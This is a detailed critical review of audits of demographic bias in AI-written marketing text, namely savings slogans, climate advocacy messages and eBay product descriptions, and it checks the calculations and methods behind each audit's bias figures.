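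Other readings of the formula don't explain the numbers. If *N* covers only the groups within one attribute, such as the three genders, then the three gender scores should add up to 2.9%, but they add up to 21%. If Yilmaz and Ashqar left out the division by lexicon size, each score is a share of the total, and the scores for all seventeen audiences should add up to 100%. The missing baseline would then have to contain a third of all the empowerment words and half of all the demographic-specific ones, even though its slogans were written for no particular audience.

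The constant ratios make it hard to accept that the percentages for gender, age and income are wrong only in scale, and that women's slogans did contain four times as many empowerment words as men's. The proportions for marital status look natural and could still be right, but Yilmaz and Ashqar's own account of the distributions creates another problem there.

### Two opposite sets of results

After the percentages, Yilmaz and Ashqar describe the curves for each lexicon. The description should match the percentages, since both come from the same slogans. The two agree on empowerment, where women, younger people, divorced people and people on lower incomes come out higher in both, but they often conflict elsewhere.

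| Lexicon and attribute | Higher in the percentages | Higher in the account of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, gender | Women | Men |
| Financial, age | Aged 18–25 | Older groups |
| Financial, income | Lowest band | Higher incomes |
| Benefits, gender | Women | Men |
| Benefits, age | Aged 18–25 | Older groups |
| Benefits, marital status | Divorced people | Married and single people |
| Benefits, income | Lowest band | No difference |
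| Demographic-specific, income | Lowest band | Higher incomes |

Yilmaz and Ashqar describe eighteen comparisons in words, including those for education. Eight of the descriptions match the percentages and eight reverse them. In the other two, they report no difference, although the percentages differ more than fivefold.

The worry that poorer readers will see fewer financial terms depends on the paper's account of the curves, but according to the percentages, slogans for the lowest income band have six times as many financial terms as those for the highest. Yilmaz and Ashqar also conclude in their discussion that, on benefits, the slogans favour married people over divorced people, while the percentage for divorced people is 17 times higher. The audit can therefore be cited in support of either direction on both income and divorce.

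The paper doesn't include the raw counts, which would settle most of this. There are only 68 of them, one for each combination of audience and lexicon. The preprint record for Yilmaz and Ashqar shows a single version, dated February 18, 2025, and no journal. The bibliography site dblp also lists the paper only as a preprint. A University of Maryland repository files it under both "journal articles" and "preprints", but its only link to the paper leads back to the preprint. There seems to be no correction, no released set of slogans and no replication by another team.

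The percentages, including the 14.0% and 3.5%, are therefore best left uncited. The sample slogans are still evidence that naming a group can change what a savings advertisement is about, at least when the prompt gives no facts about the product. The design is also worth reusing because it is simple, includes a baseline, and covers two attributes that other auditors have neglected. Rerunning it on a named model would cost little, since 1,700 slogans fill only a few dozen pages. With 100 slogans for each audience, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be up to about 14 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a fourfold gap in a reasonably common kind of word, but too large to detect subtle differences.

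### Other evidence on marital status and income

Auditors of generated advertising have mostly studied gender and age, perhaps partly for practical reasons. El Fraihi and colleagues chose them partly because Meta reports campaign results by gender and age, which let them check whom their advertisements reached. Islam also varied gender and age, along with region. The remaining evidence on marital status and income comes from texts that aren't advertisements, or from tests of what a model recommends rather than how it words a pitch.

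Models do attach associations to marital status in other kinds of writing. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined stories and to-do lists that models generated about South Asian people. Married people had the highest bias scores, often because of positive associations, and single people commonly came second, because of words with negative connotations. The paper concludes that the models glorify marriage and stigmatise the unmarried, particularly women. *StereoTales* (2026) searched for stereotypes in open-ended text from 23 models and found that five of them linked being widowed with having a disability. Slogans for divorced or widowed people could plausibly carry similar associations, but a slogan is about ten words long and meant to sell something, so it has less room than a story to invent details about a person's life.

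The evidence on income is stronger, but it concerns the prices of recommended options more than the wording. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to the emails and personal profiles of 32 invented users, all called Alex. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance.

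Priyanshu and colleagues used an agent that knew nothing about the user as their baseline. The row for "any individual", which is missing from the slogan audit, could have served the same purpose there. On average, wealthier users got flights that cost $85 more than the baseline, and poorer users got flights that cost $51 less. Most of the gap therefore came from steering richer people towards expensive seats. When the researchers blocked the financial information, gaps of between $92 and $198 shrank to $17 or less, which is good evidence that this information caused them.

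The pattern persists when models have a sales incentive. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed 23 models to favour sponsoring airlines whose flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users with signs of high socioeconomic status and 48.6% of the time to those with signs of low status. The gap varied widely between models, at 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. Ad delivery may show the opposite pattern. In a test with 91 simulated accounts, reported in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements in ChatGPT. None of these studies measured whether the wording changed with income, so the "Elite Savings Solution for High-Earners" remains a single suggestive example.

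A model can also infer income from another attribute, such as gender. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) asked GPT-4o for financial advice for invented Indian customers, varying their gender, age, education and other traits while keeping the request the same. The model also had to estimate each customer's finances. In the set of profiles without caste or district, it estimated men's initial wealth at 221,000 rupees on average and women's at 148,000. Its advice for women was more often about cautious saving and basic financial literacy, while its advice for men was more often about investment and entrepreneurship. A prompt that specifies only that the audience is women may therefore produce copy for people with less money. An audit that varies one attribute at a time, as the slogan audit did, would record this as a difference of gender alone.

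## Climate messages written for men, women and four age groups

Islam's audit of climate messages, published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, is much better documented than the audit of savings slogans. Islam names the exact models, gives the prompts and reports test results. Some of the calculations contain errors, but the paper gives enough detail to find them and, in several cases, correct them.

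The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 from the French company Mistral. All three date from 2024, so current models may write differently.

### Bare prompts and prompts with context

Each prompt asked for a 50-word message encouraging a group to adopt one of two positions. "Clean-energy" meant supporting renewable energy, and "pro-energy" meant supporting oil, gas, coal and fracking. The 16 bare prompts named only a gender, an age group (18–24, 25–44, 45–64 or 65 and over) and a position. Each model answered each bare prompt once, for a total of 48 messages.

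The other prompts added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism, the economy or human health. The pro-energy position had five themes and clean energy had six, so each model received 440 prompts (2 genders × 4 age groups × 5 regions × 11 themes), and the three models wrote 1,320 messages.

This larger set is a good test of gender because it contains 220 counterfactual pairs for each model. The bare set has only eight messages per model for each gender and four for each age group. Neither set includes a baseline prompt that names no group. Islam didn't analyse combinations of gender and age, although each model wrote 55 context-rich messages for each combination.

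Llama-3.3 seems to have misinterpreted some of the prompts. They defined "pro-energy" as support for fossil fuels, but at least three of the eight Llama messages that Islam prints are about personal vigour instead. One message for women over 65 lists "mobility and reduced fatigue" as benefits, and another, for young men, includes the words "Pro-energy habits will supercharge your life". The eight messages come from the extremes of a scoring scale, so they don't show how common the mistake was.

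### Odds ratios with very few words

To compare word choice, Islam uses an odds ratio with smoothing, which means adding a small constant to every count. Let *E* be the number of times a group's messages use a word or a list of words, and *T* the total number of words counted for that group. With *m* for men, *f* for women and *s* for the constant,

odds ratio = [(*E*ₘ + *s*) / (*T*ₘ − *E*ₘ + *s*)] ÷ [(*E*𝒻 + *s*) / (*T*𝒻 − *E*𝒻 + *s*)].

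Without the constant, a word that never appears in the women's messages would require a division by zero. Islam sets *s* to 1.

In Islam's invented example, "driven" appears 25 times among 500 adjectives for men and 10 times among 600 for women. The smoothed odds are 26/476, or 0.0546, for men and 11/591, or 0.0186, for women. The ratio is 2.93, but Islam prints 2.47. The error affects no result, because the example is invented.

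Smoothing hardly matters in that example, because the ratio without it would be 3.11. It matters a lot in the bare set, where Islam counted words from nine lists of gendered traits. All nine GPT-4o ratios fit totals of only 21 listed words for men and 24 for women, with a smoothing constant of 0.5 instead of the stated 1. On those counts, the largest ratio, 4.03 for agentic words, comes from four such words in the men's messages and one in the women's. This is weak evidence that the men's messages stress assertiveness more, because if five agentic words were scattered at random among the 45, at least four would land in the men's messages about 13% of the time.

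The same table gives GPT-4o a ratio of 1.14 for communal words, which fits a count of zero for both genders. The ratio differs from 1 only because the totals differ. Some lists also show opposite results across models. GPT-4o used ability words more for women (0.33), while Llama-3.3 used them more for men (2.66). The results are most consistent for family words, such as "home" and "children", which all three models used more for women (0.44, 0.40 and 0.43). Islam treats the bare set as a diagnostic and accepts that it is too small for significance tests.

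### Warm words and age

Islam counted words from twelve lists and compared each age group with the other three combined. In the table, warm words are most overrepresented at ages 45 to 64 in every model, although Islam writes that they are most overrepresented for seniors. For GPT-4o, the ratio is 12.12 at ages 45 to 64 and 6.27 for seniors.

The GPT-4o ratios also exceed 1 in all four age groups, although four groups can't each use warm words more than the other three do. Smoothing doesn't explain this. It can push every ratio for a rare kind of word above 1, but then the ratios for cold words, which GPT-4o apparently never used, should be between 2 and 4, and Islam reports ratios of about 0.03.

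The warmth figures match, to four decimal places, a calculation that uses the wrong total for the other three groups. The total should count all their listed words, but it is twelve times the count of their warm words, perhaps because the program added the same count once for each of the twelve lists. The calculation therefore compares every group with fixed odds of about 1 to 11 instead of with the other groups. The table shows the counts that fit the printed ratios and the ratios that Islam's stated formula would give.

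| Model and measure | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, warm words among listed words | 2 of 19 | 6 of 21 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 22 |
| GPT-4o, printed ratio | 1.54 | 4.50 | 12.12 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o, corrected ratio | 0.27 | 0.90 | 3.11 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.3, warm words among listed words | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 11 |
| Llama-3.3, printed ratio | 2.79 | 4.35 | 10.47 | 6.31 |
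| Llama-3.3, corrected ratio | 0.48 | 0.81 | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1, warm words among listed words | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 13 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1, printed ratio | 1.84 | 1.84 | 6.99 | 3.41 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1, corrected ratio | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.21 | 1.19 |

The corrected ratios are much smaller, but in every model they are still above 1 for both groups over 45 and below 1 for both younger groups. Across the three models, warm words make up 32 of the 81 listed words for people over 45 and 15 of the 80 for younger people. This difference would be notable if the words counted as warm really expressed warmth.

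Many of the words counted as warm don't express warmth in this setting. The warmth list includes every word that starts with "support" or "secur", and half of the prompts are instructions to win support for fossil fuels. Islam prints a GPT-4o message for men over 65 in which the list matches "supporting oil and gas", heating that stays "affordable and secure", and "support traditional energy". These would be three of GPT-4o's eight warm words for seniors, but none expresses warmth towards the reader.

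The same message contains four words from the competence list ("reliable", "leadership", "reliability" and "thriving"), all about fuel or the nation. This helps explain why GPT-4o's competence ratio is highest for seniors (5.04, compared with 2.25 for young adults). Yet Islam concluded in the January 2026 preprint that the models reproduce a well-known stereotype of older people as warm but less competent. Islam is more cautious in the July version and describes the competence results as less stable, but an appendix still states that younger people get more competence language.

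### Audience labels that count as stereotypes

The lists also include words that name the audience. "Woman", "lady" and "girl" count as feminine, and "man", "guy" and "dude" as masculine. "Young" counts as an energy word, and any word beginning with "senior" counts as a frailty word. A message that addresses its readers by the label in the prompt therefore scores as stereotyping them, regardless of the rest of its content.

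The ratios for Llama-3.3 are consistent with a single frailty word in its 16 bare messages, in a message for people over 65. That word must be "seniors", because one of the sample messages that Islam prints is addressed to them. Because of the calculation error, people over 65 have the lowest printed frailty ratio of the four age groups, although only their messages contain a frailty word.

The largest ratio in the age table is 18.74, for energy words in Mistral's messages to young adults. It is based on six words, and the stated formula would give about 8.2. At least one of the six words is "young", which comes from a sentence that begins "As young women".

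The results from the larger set also contain many gender labels. Islam lists the ten nouns that lean most towards each gender. Llama's list for men includes "man", "gentleman", "male", "guy", "dude", "brother" and "bro", and its list for women includes "woman", "lady", "girl", "belle" and "sister". These words confirm that the model followed the prompt but give little evidence of how it portrays men or women.

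GPT-4o's lists contain hardly any labels and are more informative. Its nouns for men include "market", "trailblazer", "adventure" and "success", and those for women include "comfort", "home", "tradition" and "voice". It used the adjectives "smart" and "iconic" more for men, and "warm" and "beloved" more for women. This looks like the familiar contrast between agentic and communal language. But there are exceptions. GPT-4o used "grandkid" more for men, and Llama used "independent" more for women and "loyal", which is on the feminine list, more for men.

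Islam reports no counts or significance tests for these words, and some are probably noise. For example, "midwest" and "southeast" are among Llama's top adjectives for men, and "northeastern" and "southern" are among those for women, even though both genders received every region equally often.

Islam then applies the Word Embedding Association Test. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The test checks whether the women's top words are closer to words about family or support, and the men's to words about career or power. All twelve scores are positive, from 0.004 to 0.218.

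However, the two highest scores, for Mistral's and Llama's nouns on the career and family test, come from lists full of labels. Embeddings learned from human writing tend to place "woman" nearer to family words than "man" is, so a model could send everyone the same message, change only the greeting, and still get a positive score. Islam could check this by deleting the labels and rerunning the test.

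The lists miss some of the clearest stereotypes. In a message for men over 65, Mistral suggested that clean energy would "save cash for fishing trips". A human reader would notice the stereotype immediately, but fishing isn't on any list.

### The Persuasion Bias Index

To measure how forceful each message is, Islam devised the Persuasion Bias Index, which adds three scores:

index = *A* + *M* + *I*.

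*A* is for agency. It compares the number of verbs that imply control, *H*, with the number that imply little control, *L*, using an existing list of verbs:

*A* = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*).

*M* is for certainty. It does the same with certain words such as "will" and "must" (*C*) and hedges such as "might" and "could" (*D*):

*M* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

*I* is 0.1 times the number of imperatives, or direct commands. A typical message has two, so its *I* is 0.2, while *A* and *M* each range from −1 to 1.

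One of Mistral's messages to women over 65 contains the commands "Save money and our planet!", "Make a difference" and "Ask about solar today", and ends with the promise "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you". All its scored verbs are high in agency, so *A* is 1. It contains "will" and no hedge, so *M* is also 1. The three commands add 0.3, for an index of 2.30, among the highest in the audit.

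If the last line had used "can" instead of "will", *M* would have been −1 and the index would have fallen to 0.30, so a single word can affect the index more than the rest of the message. A message with five words that express certainty gets the same *M* as a message with one, if neither contains a hedge.

Counting "can" as a hedge is questionable. Mistral wrote to women aged 25 to 44 in the Southwest, "let's lead the charge!" and "Together, we can power progress". This is a rallying cry, but its index is −1.70, which counts as hedged or deferential on Islam's scale. The index doesn't distinguish between "can" expressing doubt, as in "this can help", and "can" expressing confidence, as in "we can do it".

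Islam checked whether the index was just measuring how positive a message sounds. The index's correlation with a standard sentiment score was at most 0.13 in any model, so it measures something else.

### More certainty for men

The table shows the average index for each gender in the larger set, and how much each of the three scores contributes to the gap. A positive contribution means a higher score for men. The contributions come from Islam's printed averages, which add up only if messages without a scored verb count as zero for agency.

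| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 | Mistral-Large-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, men | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Index, women | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| **Gap** | **0.228** | **0.125** | **0.063** |
| From certainty | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.123 |
| From agency | 0.120 | −0.009 | −0.039 |
| From imperatives | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.020 |

The gap is statistically significant for GPT-4o (*p* = 0.002) and Llama (*p* = 0.03), but not for Mistral (*p* = 0.41). The audit's strongest result is for certainty, the only measure that is higher for men in all three models. Its *p*-values (0.0003, 0.0025 and 0.0035) would remain significant after a strict correction for the twelve gender comparisons Islam made.

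All three models wrote more hedged messages than certain ones for both women and men, and the difference was larger for women. Nearly every message scores −1, 0 or 1 on certainty, so the average scores can be converted into how many more messages were hedged than certain. In GPT-4o, the difference was 41 out of 220 messages for women and 14 out of 220 for men. It was 70 and 39 in Llama, and 57 and 30 in Mistral.

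If most of the hedges were "might" and "perhaps", the messages for women were more tentative. If most were "can", women may have been getting more lines like "Together, we can", which express communal encouragement rather than a lack of confidence. Counting "can" separately would show which is the case.

The evidence on agency is weaker. GPT-4o used more high-agency verbs for men (*p* = 0.04), while Llama and Mistral used more for women, but not significantly so. Llama's result is based on only 70 of its 440 messages, because the rest contained no verb that could be scored with the list. GPT-4o had 298 messages that could be scored, and Mistral had 241.

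The models also used slightly more commands in messages for women than in those for men. The average was 2.35 against 2.20 in GPT-4o, 2.17 against 2.10 in Llama and 2.30 against 2.10 in Mistral. Only Mistral's difference was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after the correction, whereas the certainty results do. Still, the women's messages contained at least as many commands as the men's, so it is hard to call the men's more forceful in general.

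### No consistent pattern by age

The index varies with age, but each model has its own pattern.

| Model | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.429 | 0.455 | 0.572 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.033 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | 0.248 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.318 |

Messages for readers aged 45 to 64 have the highest index in GPT-4o and Llama and the lowest in Mistral. Islam reports a test for only one of the six pairs of age groups, 45 to 64 against 65 and over. In GPT-4o, the index was significantly higher for the 45 to 64 group (*p* = 0.03). In Mistral it was higher for seniors, but not significantly (*p* = 0.055), and in Llama there was no clear difference. Llama had a large gap in agency between the two groups, 0.86 against 0.31, but those averages appear to come from only 21 and 26 scored messages.

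None of the models has its highest index for young adults. In the abstract of the January preprint, Islam nevertheless wrote that persuasion scores were "significantly higher for messages tailored to younger or male audiences", although the preprint contains the same age figures. In the abstract of the July version, Islam keeps the claim about men but reports that age differences "vary across models". Anyone who cites the audit as evidence that messages for young people are more persuasive is probably relying on the preprint.

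Islam's revised conclusion still describes text for younger people as more assertive and less hedged. The certainty scores give this limited support. GPT-4o and Mistral hedged more in text for seniors than in text for young adults, but Llama did the reverse, and Islam reports no significance test for that comparison.

### Formality and emotion

Age has a much clearer effect on formality. Islam ran every message in the larger set through a classifier, a program trained to judge how formal a text is. All three models wrote significantly less formal messages for young adults than for each of the other three age groups. One message to young women opens with "Hey there, change-makers!", and one to young men begins with "Y'all".

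Llama's messages for seniors were less formal than those for people aged 25 to 44, so formality didn't always rise with age. Two of the differences printed for Llama imply a gap of 0.118 between the 45–64 group and seniors, but the table gives 0.054. The result for young adults doesn't depend on that comparison.

Someone who holds the relevance view could reasonably call casual language for 18-year-olds good tailoring, because it doesn't assume they have a particular interest or weakness. Many young adults may still find it irritating.

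Only Llama's messages differed significantly in formality by gender, and they were more formal for women. The preprint had reported the same for GPT-4o, but with a *p*-value of 0.075, which is above the usual threshold, and Islam dropped that claim from the published version. Forms of address may explain part of Llama's result, since a text that calls its readers "dude" or "bro" will probably sound less formal than one that calls them "ladies".

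Islam used a Google classifier that gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for each of 27 emotions and for neutral. The gender comparison covers two clean-energy themes, future generations and support for climate policy, with 20 messages per gender for each theme and model. Llama's messages about future generations scored 0.31 for caring when written for women and 0.15 when written for men. GPT-4o's scored 0.31 for approval when written for women and 0.39 when written for men. These differences are big enough that a reader might notice them.

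Most of the other differences are small. Islam's paper also associates women's messages with sadness and grief, but Llama's sadness scores on climate policy were 0.0014 for women and 0.0011 for men, which means the classifier found practically no sadness in either. The 28 scores, two themes and three models give 168 comparisons, of which about eight should pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Since 25 did, emotional tone probably does differ somewhat by gender, but it is unclear which of the smaller differences are real.

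The age results are similar. In messages about the economy, Llama's caring score was 0.41 for seniors and 0.26 for young adults, while its optimism score was 0.17 for seniors and 0.27 for young adults. The admiration score of GPT-4o's patriotic messages was 0.38 for seniors and 0.23 for young adults. Islam describes the smaller differences less reliably. He attributes confusion and disgust to Mistral's economic messages for older people, but in the table both scores are higher for the young.

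### Whether context widens the gaps

Islam concludes that adding a theme and a region to the prompt widens the differences between groups. This would matter to advertisers, who usually give a model more than a demographic label. But the audit has no like-for-like comparison that could support the claim.

Islam measured formality, emotion and persuasion only in the larger set, because the bare set was too small. The bare set's results for word choice are ratios for whole lists of words, while the larger set's are the top ten words for each group and the embedding scores, so we can't tell whether a gap grew.

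A larger sample also makes a gap of the same size easier to detect. GPT-4o's certainty gap of 0.12 was highly significant with 220 messages per gender. With eight per gender, as in the bare set, a gap would have to reach nearly 0.4 to be significant, so the same gap could be present in both sets but be significant in only one.

Context could also make the gaps smaller, since a model given a theme can write about the theme instead of the reader's age and sex. Running each of the 16 bare prompts 28 times would produce 448 messages per model, about as many as in the larger set, and an auditor could then score both sets the same way. To separate the effects of theme and region, the auditor would also need prompts that add only one of them. Islam has released the prompt templates and evaluation code, so these tests would be fairly easy to run.

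The result might not apply to product advertising. These advocacy messages ask people to support an energy policy or a way of living, and most have no price or specification that tailoring could displace. Islam expects the size and form of the differences to vary by topic, and names consumer advertising as one area where they might.

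## Product descriptions for men's and women's goods on eBay

Kelly and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 product descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote and that appeared on eBay in September 2023. The savings slogans and climate messages, by contrast, came from prompts that researchers wrote for a test.

When people list an item on eBay, they enter a title, a category, the item's condition and optional details such as brand, colour and size. The model turns these fields into a paragraph. It receives no description of the shopper and no instruction to write for women or men. But eBay sorts clothing into men's and women's departments, so the input usually shows which gender a garment is meant for. The audit is therefore better evidence about tools that work from product data, like Google's, than about tools in which an advertiser describes the audience.

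### From 10,000 descriptions to 120

Kelly and colleagues first had people read the descriptions to find out what kinds of bias occur, before counting any. Twenty annotators, who evaluate AI-generated text full-time for an e-commerce company, divided up the descriptions and looked for toxic language, stereotypes, objectification and "exclusionary norms", which are statements about what is normal that leave some people out. The annotators flagged 7,527 descriptions, far more than expected, partly because they had misunderstood the instructions. For example, they flagged any text that mentioned whom an item was for, such as "great for any baseball fan".

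Four experts could not review that many descriptions, so Kelly and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o, with extra examples to clear up the misunderstandings. This left 120. The experts, who worked on diversity and inclusion or on AI red teaming (deliberately looking for failures in AI systems), then each wrote detailed comments on 30. No two experts read the same description, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed.

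The GPT-4o step probably discarded many relevant descriptions. One of the researchers read 200 of the discarded descriptions and found no problems, but with a sample of that size, up to 1.5% of all those discarded could still have had problems. At that rate, GPT-4o would have missed about 110 descriptions, almost as many as it kept.

The audit's later counts suggest that more than 120 of the original 10,000 descriptions were biased. Kelly and colleagues treat phrases such as "designed for women" as exclusionary, and found them in 8.6% of GPT-3.5's descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories in a larger sample from the same month. At that rate, the original 10,000 descriptions would have included about 190 with such a phrase, more than the 120 that GPT-4o kept across all kinds of bias. The process was a reasonable way to collect examples of bias, but not to estimate how common it is.

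Neither the annotators nor an automatic toxicity detector found any toxic language in the 10,000 descriptions, so an ordinary safety filter would not have flagged any of them.

### Six kinds of gender bias

The experts could comment on any social group, but most of the problems they identified concerned gender. Kelly and colleagues sorted these into six categories.

| Category | What the description does | Example |
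|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | Treats one size as normal, or as right for everybody | A size 4 dress is "a great fit for most" |
| Target group exclusion | Stresses one gender so much that other buyers may feel unwelcome | Pajama pants are "designed exclusively for men" |
| Target group assumptions | Names a gender when the listing doesn't | A baby bottle is "a must-have for any mom" |
| Bias in advertised features | Praises different qualities in men's and women's products | Women's clothes will "turn heads everywhere you go" |
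| Product–activity associations | Suggests different uses for men and women | A women's coat is good for "running errands" |
| Persuasion disparities | Urges people to buy one gender's products more often | "Order these jeans today" appears more often for men |

To measure how common these problems were, Kelly and colleagues took 50,000 listings for each of two models that eBay had used. The first set contained GPT-3.5's descriptions from September 2023. The second contained descriptions from July 2024 by eBay's own model, which the company had trained further on e-commerce data.

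### Phrases about size and gender

Phrases about body size, such as "all bodies", "any size" and "fits most women", appeared in 14.3% of clothing descriptions from eBay's model and 10.1% of those from GPT-3.5. Most clothes on eBay are second-hand, and a listing typically offers a single garment in one size, so a claim that it suits "all shapes and sizes" is usually false and irritating to the people it doesn't fit.

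But these figures hardly differ between women's and men's clothing. eBay's model used the phrases in 14.3% of descriptions of women's clothing and 14.2% of those of men's. GPT-3.5 used them in 10.7% and 9.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.13). The reviewers did notice some language specific to women's clothing, such as "show off your curves" for a dress. But "curves" isn't on the list of phrases, so the count doesn't measure how common such language was.

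The descriptions also often presented a product as meant for only one group of people (target group exclusion). For clothing, shoes and accessories, descriptions from both eBay's model and GPT-3.5 contained about two gendered words on average. Phrases such as "made for men" appeared in 11.4% of the descriptions from eBay's model and 8.6% of those from GPT-3.5. One paragraph about a pair of track pants used "boy" four times. Kelly and colleagues accept that the model was only repeating the department on the listing, but argue that the repetition could put off other children who might wear the pants.

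The audit also counts phrases like "men and women" and "moms and dads", because these leave out nonbinary people. Both models used them in about 11% of baby item descriptions and 6% of toy descriptions. It is debatable whether this is bias, since a seller who writes "for men and women" is probably trying to include everybody. Another example, from the annotators' instructions, recommends the dice game Yahtzee for "mom, dad, and the kids", which leaves out single parents. This is one of the few places where the audit touches on marital status.

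### Calls to action

Phrases such as "don't miss out" and "order today" were more common in descriptions of men's products. GPT-3.5 used them in 27.0% of men's descriptions and 21.5% of women's, an odds ratio of 1.35. For eBay's model, the rates were 24.2% and 21.3%, an odds ratio of 1.18. Both gaps are statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001 and *p* = 0.024).

The men's and women's products were different, which weakens this comparison. Suppose a model used calls to action in 30% of descriptions of casual clothes and 20% of descriptions of dressy ones, regardless of gender. If 70% of the men's listings and 15% of the women's were casual, the overall rates would be exactly 27.0% and 21.5%. The real difference in products is probably less extreme, but it could account for part of the gap, and perhaps all of the smaller gap.

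Kelly and colleagues could have tested this using descriptions they generated for another part of the audit, 25,000 per model, in which the men's and women's products were identical. They don't report how many calls to action those descriptions contain.

It also isn't clear who loses from the gap. If calls to action work, having fewer of them may slightly reduce sales for people selling women's clothes, but shoppers might be glad to see fewer. The pattern doesn't carry over to the climate messages, where all three models gave women slightly more commands than men.

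### The same product with a different label

The 25,000 descriptions come from the strongest part of the audit. Kelly and colleagues chose 50 products and made a counterfactual pair for each by changing the gender in the listing. Each model then wrote 500 descriptions per pair.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell whether a description came from the men's or women's version. It used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, and they first masked gendered terms such as "women" so that it couldn't rely on them. The classifier was more than 90% accurate for both models, compared with 50% for guessing.

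For a pair of children's jeans, the most predictive words included "adventure", "toughest" and "lasting" for the boys' version and "dressy", "fashion", "silhouette" and "flattering" for the girls'. For a pair of sunglasses, they included "hiking", "beach" and "outdoor activities" for the men's version and "lounging", "running errands" and "town" for the women's.

These are stereotypes in the sense used here because the jeans were the same, and the listing gave the model no reason to think that the boys' pair would last longer or that the girls' pair was more flattering. A parent who wants hard-wearing jeans for a girl may also find less information in the description about how well they last.

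The 90% figure shows that the descriptions are easy to tell apart, but not how different they are. A single word could produce this figure if it appeared in 80% of the girls' descriptions and none of the boys'. So could 41 unrelated clues that each pointed to the correct gender only 60% of the time, because a majority of them would be right in about 90% of cases. A shopper would probably notice the first kind of difference and miss the second. Word frequencies for the two versions would help distinguish these possibilities, but Kelly and colleagues don't report them.

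Two details of the method could also have raised the accuracy. The only list of gendered terms in the paper includes "lady" and "dude" but not "her", "his" or "feminine". If the researchers masked only the listed words, the others may have given the classifier easy clues. They also don't say whether they tested it on descriptions left out of its training. A classifier with thousands of word pairs to draw on may partly memorise its training texts, which would make it less accurate on new ones.

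Kelly and colleagues took the 50 products from descriptions that the expert reviewers had highlighted, so a model had already written something questionable about each one. The difference might be smaller for randomly chosen clothes, and there might be none for a phone charger. The pairs show that changing the label can change the description a great deal, but they don't show how often this happens across eBay.

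### Products with no stated gender

When a listing didn't specify a gender, the models almost never added one. Kelly and colleagues searched for gendered words in descriptions of such products and removed irrelevant matches, such as summaries of film plots. This left 45 descriptions from eBay's model and 43 from GPT-3.5, less than 0.1% of the 50,000 in each set.

The few that remained, fewer than one in every thousand descriptions, were stereotypical. The models treated dolls, jewellery, microwaves and baby supplies as products for women or girls, and tools, flasks and motorcycle-themed decorations as products for men.

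The true rate for these products must be somewhat higher, because the 50,000 listings include many clothes with a stated gender. It is also unclear which listings the search covered. Toys made up about a tenth of GPT-3.5's listings, and 6.1% of toy descriptions, or about 300, contained a phrase like "boys and girls". But the search for gendered words returned fewer than 150 matches in total before any were removed, so it must have skipped either most toys or phrases that name both genders. Even if it covered only a tenth of the listings, 45 cases would be less than 1% of them.

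This result deserves as much weight as the classifier's 90% accuracy. The two are compatible because the classifier result concerns what a model writes once the listing has named a gender, while the search concerns whether the model names one unprompted. Advertisers worried that a model will insert "perfect for moms" into copy for an ordinary household product can take some comfort from the eBay figures.

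A word search can't detect subtler assumptions, though. One example in the annotators' instructions is a small pink bicycle listed without a department. Its description never mentions women but says the colour "adds a touch of style". The description of a black bicycle in the men's department says it is "ideal for men who love to cycle". An auditor could test whether pink products generally get more feminine descriptions by running the masked-word classifier on listings without a stated gender.

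### What the eBay figures leave open

The audit had no human-written descriptions for comparison, so it can't show whether the models made eBay's descriptions better or worse. Earlier research on Amazon listings found similar stereotypes.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 was already dated when the paper came out in June 2025, and eBay's model is from July 2024. A newer model might use fewer stock phrases such as "order now" and "all shapes and sizes", since it is easy to instruct a model to avoid them. It is harder to predict whether it would still describe boys' jeans as tough and girls' jeans as flattering.

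### Later audits of retail text

Amazon researchers later used a different design to test product descriptions in *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance* (Sagae, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They searched Amazon for products for 13 groups, including women, Muslims and people with physical disabilities. They collected 5,145 products and had Meta's Llama 3.2 write a description of each from the seller's list of features. The prompt did not name the group.

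The model's descriptions were about equally close in meaning to the sellers' own for every group. But this measure is probably too coarse to detect a change of framing, since a description that praised the cut of some jeans instead of their strength would still clearly be about the same jeans. The model's descriptions of products from the searches for women scored higher for sexually explicit language, but the sellers' own were also more explicit, so the model may only have been reproducing what was in the listings. Sagae and colleagues could not rule out that some sellers had used AI too. Because each group had different products, the test can't show whether the model would describe the same item differently for women.

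In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for customers of a specified race and gender, and to explain why each product would suit that group. They collected 15 answers for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, 225 in total. After they removed pronouns and racial terms, a classifier could distinguish racial groups with 98% accuracy, but averaged only 70% for gender, with a spread of 21 points.

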